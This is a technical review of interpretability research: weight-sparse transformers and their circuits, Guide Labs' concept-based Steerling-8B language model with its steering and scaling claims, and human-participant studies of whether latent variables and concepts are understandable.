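To test whether this made the models easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string.

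For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream) gets an on–off switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data. With the model's weights fixed, the search adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+c\,k$$

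where k is the number of nodes left on and c sets how much each one costs. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15 nats, which means that the model gives the correct continuation a probability of about 86% on (geometric) average. The nodes that remain, and the nonzero weights between them, form the task's circuit. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of those weights, called edges, averaged over the tasks.

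Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the error in predicting ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Some of that difference comes from how circuit size is measured. The search removes nodes, and in a dense model every connection between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, even one too weak to matter. They say it would be better to prune edges directly.

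They also ran the opposite test, switching off only the circuits. Performance on the tasks fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Reading the circuits

A small circuit may still be incomprehensible, so the researchers worked through three by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

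The circuit for lists determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average leads the model to write two. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list would average only 0.05, and the model would presumably write one bracket instead of two.

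The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These tests are stronger evidence than the pruning results, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have predicted the wrong errors. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims of this kind.

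The string circuit was easier to isolate than the others. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, and the task uses nine of them, so a reader might find the circuit without knowing the task. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the explanation omits another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 more edges. For more complex tasks, several nodes often share a concept and also serve other functions. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they respond, as leaky concept scores do, so a description of when they are active is incomplete.

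### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, circuits became smaller but the pretraining loss rose. Larger models improved this trade-off. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. A wider model has more ways to place its connections and has fewer of them per neuron. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

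Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The larger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current hardware gains little from zeros scattered through a matrix. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore give up accuracy by choosing a sparse model, since the same money would buy a far better dense one. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

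They therefore tried using a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a pair of learned maps called a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training brings the converted activations close to the real ones. It also penalises hybrid networks, which start in one model and finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

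In one test, the researchers switched a channel of the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark from double to single, and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers had picked both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. The two edits show that the bridge can transfer a change, but the dense model may still compute its answers differently from the sparse one.

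### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a single description of when a weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A large language model then wrote 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify those places.

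To score a function, they restored the weight only on tokens where the function returned "true", and then only on tokens where it returned "false". Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight on the "true" tokens lowers the loss to 2.002, those tokens account for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it on the "false" tokens lowers the loss to 2.009, those account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, and a weight passes at 0.75 or above. The function can return "true" for at most half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions that cover nearly everything.

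The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high. The two stories models have the same architecture, but one has about 98% of its weights set to zero.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
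| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. Most weights in the sparse models remain unexplained on the strictest test, though about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss pass it.

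The stories pair is the fairest comparison. Out of every 10,000 weights, the sparse model has about 200 that are not zero, and 19 of those pass the strictest test. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero and 150 pass. Sparsity therefore reduced the number of unreadable weights from about 9,850 to 181, but it also reduced the number of readable ones from 150 to 19. Even those 19 are only partly explained, because a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

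### Concept bottlenecks for generators

Concept bottleneck classifiers give meanings to the variables just before the output instead of making every weight readable. But an image generator also has to produce the background, the lighting and everything else that its list of concepts omits.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report by Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, describes Ismail and colleagues' concept bottleneck generative models from 2024. These models have one channel for named concepts and a second, unsupervised channel for everything else. An added loss pushes the two channels' embeddings toward being orthogonal (at right angles), so that the second channel does not repeat what the first contains.

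Making the named and unnamed channels orthogonal does not guarantee that the unnamed channel is free of the named concept. Suppose b is 1 for a face with a beard and 0 for one without. If the named channel outputs (b, 0) and the unnamed channel outputs (0, b), the two are always orthogonal, yet the unnamed channel holds a complete copy of the concept. Switching off "beard" in the named channel might therefore still produce a face with a beard.

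A penalty on the covariances between the two channels would detect this copy, but not every kind of copy. For example, if a named value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square has zero covariance with it but still shows whether the value is zero.

Image quality is a poor test of the design because the unnamed channel can carry information that bypasses the named concepts. A better test is to change one concept and check that the image changes only in that respect.

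Ismail and colleagues extended the approach to protein language models in 2025, and Andersson and colleagues used it in 2026 to generate altered versions of single-cell data. Guide Labs notes that all these models are much smaller than its own and have far fewer concepts.

### How Steerling-8B splits its predictions

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with about eight billion parameters, is a diffusion model for text. It starts from masked tokens and fills them in, working through the text in blocks of 64. After the last of its 32 layers, a concept module splits each token's hidden state h into three parts:

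$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as investing or a sarcastic tone. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that have no names, and the residual ε is whatever remains. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible output token y splits in the same way:

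$$\ell_y=\hat k^{\top}W_y+\hat u^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

Here W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. A user can therefore see exactly how much "risk" or "investing" added to a word's score.

An automated pipeline produced the concept list and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text, one passage at a time. The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}$$

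- **The language-modelling loss** penalises wrong guesses for masked tokens.
- **The concept loss** compares named concepts with the labels. The labels don't specify which words express a concept, so the model combines its token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once. Two tokens with scores of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the correctly labelled named concepts leave out.
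- **The independence loss** penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts.

To limit leakage, training also replaces the predicted named concepts with the true labels some of the time. Guide Labs tested this on a smaller model by phasing the replacement out completely. Accuracy did not change, but the concepts matched their names much less well. An AI judge rated how well the words each concept makes more likely fit its name, and the average rating fell from about 3.7 out of 5 to 2.6.

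### The residual and the unnamed concepts

The residual ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. Like the reconstruction error that researchers keep when they edit a sparse autoencoder's features, it preserves the original prediction, so the split itself does not reduce accuracy. Any reduction comes from the extra loss terms and from training steps that drop part of the residual to make the model rely on it less.

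This also means that the concept module is a bottleneck only if the residual is small. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller model, its loss was worse throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guide Labs kept the residual.

To measure how much of a prediction goes through concepts, it uses the score

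$$\text{Concept contribution}=\frac{|\hat k^{\top}W_y|+|\hat u^{\top}W_y|}{|\hat k^{\top}W_y|+|\hat u^{\top}W_y|+|\varepsilon^{\top}W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B's average concept contribution is 0.876, but this doesn't show how much of the model people can read, because the numerator includes both named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the contribution is 0.875, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. The use of absolute values can also mislead, because it hides cancellation. If the three parts are 5, −5 and 1, the contribution is 0.91, although the first two cancel and the token's score equals the residual.

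An unnamed concept is no easier to interpret than the residual until someone examines the words it makes more likely. Researchers study the features of a sparse autoencoder in much the same way.

### Whether the concepts control the text

Training on labels makes the "finance" score high in text about finance, but the model may predict words from other information. In Steerling-8B, every active named concept affects the output scores by a calculable amount. However, the unnamed concepts and the residual may carry the same information, and most of the computation happens in the layers before the module. A better test of control is to raise a concept's score and check whether the generated text changes to match.

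Guide Labs did this for 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers. An AI judge rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing, each from 0 to 2. The last row shows the model after 150 billion tokens of further training.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
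| Concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Concept vector added, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first attempt partly supports the objection. About a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors, and the generated text deteriorated. The model had learned to recognise the concepts from more than a trillion tokens of labelled text, but people could not reliably use them to control it.

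Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to concept vectors by adding them during four short training phases with two new losses. One loss rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and the other for giving high probability to words typical of that concept. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19, and none of five benchmark scores changed by more than two percentage points. Adding concept vectors to the final model still scored no higher than describing the concept in the earlier version's prompt.

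These results show that training can add a working control with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about what the model does when nobody is steering it, because the second loss directly rewarded the behaviour the judge checked for. One could instead set a single named concept to zero during ordinary writing, hold the other parts fixed, and check whether only that concept disappears from the text.

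Guide Labs found that subtracting a concept can have side effects. Subtracting its concept for academic and commercial publishing made publishing words less likely, as intended, but it also made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept's vector had made those tokens less likely. Guide Labs now limits the correction to tokens that the concept makes more likely. This prevents the unwanted words, but the concept's name still doesn't describe all of the vector's effects.

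### Whether the cost grows with scale

Guide Labs claims that concepts impose "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". To test this, it trained diffusion models and autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, with and without the concept module. It trained several sizes of each at four computing budgets and found the lowest loss at each budget. It then fitted curves in which the lowest loss is proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation. A separate fit estimates the limiting loss, which is the loss that unlimited data and model size would achieve.

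| Model | Exponent α | Fall in loss for 10 times the compute | Limiting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 |

The "offset" is a difference between exponents, not a fixed difference in loss. Taken literally, these curves imply that concept models improve faster and eventually overtake ordinary ones. That is doubtful, and Guide Labs does not believe it either. Guide Labs uses the same number of concepts in every model, so the concept module takes up about 89% of a ten-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The module therefore hurts the smallest models most, which makes the concept models' curves too steep. The limiting losses look equally doubtful, since adding a concept module doesn't make text more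 predictable.

The evidence also covers a narrower range than the claim. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the concept models used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so their ranges overlap only about tenfold. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, but there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This comparison tests how well Guide Labs can forecast a concept model's loss, but it does not measure how much the concepts increase that loss.

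It is still plausible that large models lose little accuracy, because the module is a small part of a large model and the residual carries whatever the concepts miss. The fits don't establish how large the loss is or rule out that it grows slowly with scale.

All four of Guide Labs' interpretability measures improved with more computation. One of them, the concept loss, measures how accurately the model predicts the labels, so a more capable model would probably do better on it anyway. Concept contribution and the match between concepts' names and the words they favour also rose, though Steerling-8B scored slightly below the forecast on both.

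### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used between two and 16 times as much computation. It reports that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of them on average. The table gives the average over all seven benchmarks and over the five that don't test mathematics.

| Model | All seven | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
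| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below their average and 23% below the best of them. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14% to 44% after further training on a mixture with more mathematics and code.

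These models differ in data, design and computation, so the table can't show how much the concepts reduce accuracy. Part of the gap has other causes. Guide Labs found that it had masked too much of the text late in training, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before further training restored it. The peers are also not recent; they came out between 2023 and early 2025. Every figure for Steerling-8B comes from the company that built it. An independent group could learn more by training the same model with and without the module.

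### Why the headlines differ

Gao and colleagues report that interpretability trades off against capability, and Guide Labs reports that it hardly does. They measured different things.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What is readable | The steps of a computation, for simple tasks | Named contributions to the final scores |
| Measure of interpretability | Edges in a pruned circuit | Label accuracy, independence, concept contribution, match with names |
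| Measure of accuracy | Loss in predicting Python code | Loss in predicting masked text; benchmarks |
| Restriction | Nearly every weight in the network | Extra losses around the last hidden state |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | A small change in scaling exponents |

Restricting nearly every weight affects everything the network computes. Steerling-8B's 32 layers are ordinary dense ones, and its residual preserves whatever the concepts fail to represent, so it should lose much less accuracy. But its users learn less about the computation. They can see that "risk" raised a word's score, but not how the layers determined that the passage was about risk. A reader can follow every step of the string circuit, though it only chooses between two quotation marks.

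The two studies could be compared on the same scale if someone pruned Steerling-8B to find its circuits for the 20 Python tasks. Its training doesn't reward small circuits, so these circuits would probably be about as large as those of an ordinary dense model.

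## Studies with human participants

Researchers need human participants to test whether a person could work out what a variable means, because neither disentanglement scores nor the AI judge that rated Steerling-8B's concepts can show this. They can ask participants to match a target image by moving latent variables, predict what a model or one of its units will do, name a concept, or correct a concept that the model got wrong.

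### Matching a target image

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built a matching task for generative models. A program drew two latent codes at random and decoded both. The participant got a control, usually a slider, for each latent variable of the first code and tried to make its output match the output of the second. The two outputs had to reach at least 90% agreement on simple artificial data or 75% on handwritten digits. Participants could skip a question after trying for 30 or 45 seconds.

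Ross and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. They used three datasets: dSprites, Sinelines (curves that each add a straight line to a sine wave) and MNIST digits. For each of the first two, 15 people each tried an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latent variables were the true factors. For MNIST, which has no known factors, a separate group of 15 tried each model. The table shows the versions with five sliders. One MNIST model also had a variable trained on digit labels.

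| Data | Model | Reconstruction error | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 8.1 | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 8.9 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 3.3 | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 0.0 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
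| MNIST | Autoencoder | 15.5 | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 16.2 | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 20.8 | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On both artificial datasets, people matched more targets when DCI disentanglement was higher. Three models per dataset are too few to show how closely the two measures agree, and the difficulty ratings differ from the disentanglement scores. Both VAEs scored 0.40, but people found the one for dSprites much harder. Two of its sliders moved the object diagonally, which confused a participant who thought aloud while using it. Another participant quickly worked out that one slider in the Sinelines VAE changed the line's slope and another changed its height.

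On MNIST, the β-TCVAE was easier to use than the autoencoder but reconstructed digits less accurately. Adding digit labels improved the β-TCVAE on both measures, so at least part of its extra error was avoidable. On Sinelines, the true factors gave the lowest error and the most matches.

An inaccurate model can still get a high matching rate, because the same model produces the targets. A decoder that produced the same image for every code would get a perfect score. Ross and colleagues considered a milder version of this problem, in which a model that can produce fewer distinct images is easier to match by chance. They responded that the β-TCVAE with digit labels had lower reconstruction error than the plain β-TCVAE, which suggests a wider range of images, yet people still matched more of its targets.

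People can also succeed without understanding the sliders. Some participants moved one slider at a time while watching the agreement percentage, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. The names people gave the variables are better evidence of understanding. Of the five students who thought aloud while using the five-slider MNIST models, four independently called the labelled model's digit variable "number", "digit" or "class". None of the autoencoder's variables got more than one name.

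The reported averages may understate the gap between good and bad models. In the MNIST study, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. With ten sliders, they kept 42% of the participants who used the autoencoder and 88% of those who used the model with digit labels. The participants they kept matched an average of 35% and 71% of targets, respectively. Including the excluded participants would lower these averages to about 15% and 62%.

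Static pictures worked much less well. Ross and colleagues showed other participants examples of a variable at different values, then asked whether it was low, medium or high in a new case. On Sinelines, people who saw groups of examples answered correctly 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. If the task measured understanding, one would expect higher accuracy for the true factors. Participants said they matched pictures by eye. A version with latent traversals did not reliably distinguish the models either, which is a problem for papers that use traversals as their main evidence of interpretability.

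### Predicting what activates a unit

A classifier has no decoder, so people cannot change its variables and watch an image change. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) instead tested whether people could predict what activates a single unit. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two other images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

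The study covered 767 units in nine vision models. The models had 6.8 to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to how well people could predict their units.

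When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, people did worse, and their scores were lower for more accurate models. The paper's abstract describes "modern models sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", a stronger claim than the results support. Most differences between models were not statistically significant when people saw photographs. The nine models also differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

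The 80% figure also overstates how well people could predict a unit's behaviour in general, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images.

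Units with sparser activation were no easier to interpret. However, the study tested only individual units, so it could miss a concept that a network stores as a direction across many units, which is what sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

### Naming concepts

Researchers can also ask several people to name the same concept and see whether they agree. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Mechanical Turk participants wrote their own labels for automatically discovered concepts. Consistent labels suggest that people recognise the same thing, even when there is no known correct label.

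Guide Labs used a naming task to check Steerling-8B's concept library, because the language model that named the concepts might have given plausible names to meaningless groups of text. For each of 100 concepts, the company listed words that were unusually common in the concept's texts. For example, a word that makes up 0.2% of those texts and 0.01% of all texts is 20 times as common as usual and would rank high.

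Nine annotators saw only these lists of words, named each list, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a concept. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses and a 3 in 27%, and they rated the list as incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. The names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. In paired comparisons, the library's name beat a human-written one with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66).

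These ratings are evidence that the language model can name a group of texts. They don't measure what share of the whole library is readable, because the sample weighted ten subject groups equally, although science alone makes up 38% of the concepts. Guide Labs also acknowledges that some word lists were ambiguous, some concepts needed expert knowledge, and annotators judged names against word lists without seeing the full texts.

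The study also did not test whether users understand Steerling-8B. The words came from labelled texts, not from the concept vectors that the model learned. Researchers could test understanding by showing people a concept's name and asking them to predict how raising its score would change the model's writing.

### How many concepts people can use

Even well-named concepts are of little use if there are too many to check. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked four groups, totalling 125 Mechanical Turk participants, to identify which of four scene types a model had predicted. Three groups looked at ten photographs of scenes and marked which concepts were present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A program then added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each scene type. The fourth group saw example images of each scene type instead.

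For the groups that used concepts, the last column shows how often their marks gave the highest score to the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts found | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

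When the lists of concepts were longer, participants took more time and missed more of the concepts, but their predictions did not improve. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples, but the study was too small to rule out a useful advantage. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of eight concepts over examples runs from about −9 to 18 percentage points.

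The researchers also recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from people's preferences. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition was already getting worse between 8 and 16 concepts, and the researchers did not test it above 32. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts.

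### Corrections by people who make mistakes

The experiment also suggests how much human error could reduce the benefit of correcting a concept model. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concept labels gave the highest score to the model's prediction, so a participant who made no mistakes would have answered 100% correctly. Guessing among the four scene types would give 25%, and the groups that used concepts answered about 64% correctly. Their mistakes removed nearly half of the possible improvement over guessing.

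These participants marked every concept from scratch. Someone correcting a concept bottleneck model would start from the model's scores and change only those that looked wrong. A change helps only when the person is right and the model is wrong, but Koh and colleagues simulated corrections that always supplied the true label.

On bird photographs, replacing all of the model's concept scores with one person's answers could make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues' models disagreed with the species-level labels on about four of the 112 concepts per photograph. At the rate Saralajew and colleagues measured, a single crowdworker would disagree on about 20. Even when the worker is right about the photograph, the answers could lead to worse predictions, because the model's final layer learned from the species-level labels.

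Users might do much better if they changed only the scores they were sure about. Researchers could measure the benefit by letting people choose which scores to change, then comparing the model's accuracy before the changes, after them, and when the same scores are changed using error-free labels.

### Whether readable models improve decisions

People may understand a model and still not make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made nearly identical predictions, so any difference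 between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. The test statistic reported for the first experiment implies an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. But these participants followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

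Seeing the weights could also make it harder for people to catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price. The differences were about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics.

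In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the researchers found no such difference. In the fourth, a warning about the apartment's unusual layout also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. The harm was fairly small and seems avoidable, but the results give little reason to assume that a readable latent code would help people catch errors, especially since most latent variables are much less familiar than bathrooms and square footage.

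### Small samples and unfamiliar users

The largest of these decision experiments used a simple linear model, while the studies of latent variables and concepts often had small groups. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) used people's responses to choose between models, with seven or nine participants per model, and found no statistically significant differences. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they set a significance threshold of p = 0.00011. The difference in matching rates between the five-slider MNIST autoencoder and the model with digit labels was about 1.5 standard deviations, but at p = 0.0006 it did not meet this threshold.

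The tasks were also short. The MNIST study on Mechanical Turk took 15 minutes on average, and participants in the concept study saw ten photographs. A scientist who used the same model for months might learn to read variables that seem meaningless in a first session. They might also notice problems that don't appear in a short task, such as a variable whose meaning changes on unusual inputs.

Most participants were crowdworkers or students, not the doctors or scientists who might rely on such models. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect machine-learning expertise to make little difference to recognising concepts in images. That seems reasonable for beds and chairs, but checking the concepts in a knee X-ray model requires recognising bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists would probably make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, so crowdworkers' results are a poor guide to how much a hospital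 could gain from correcting the model.
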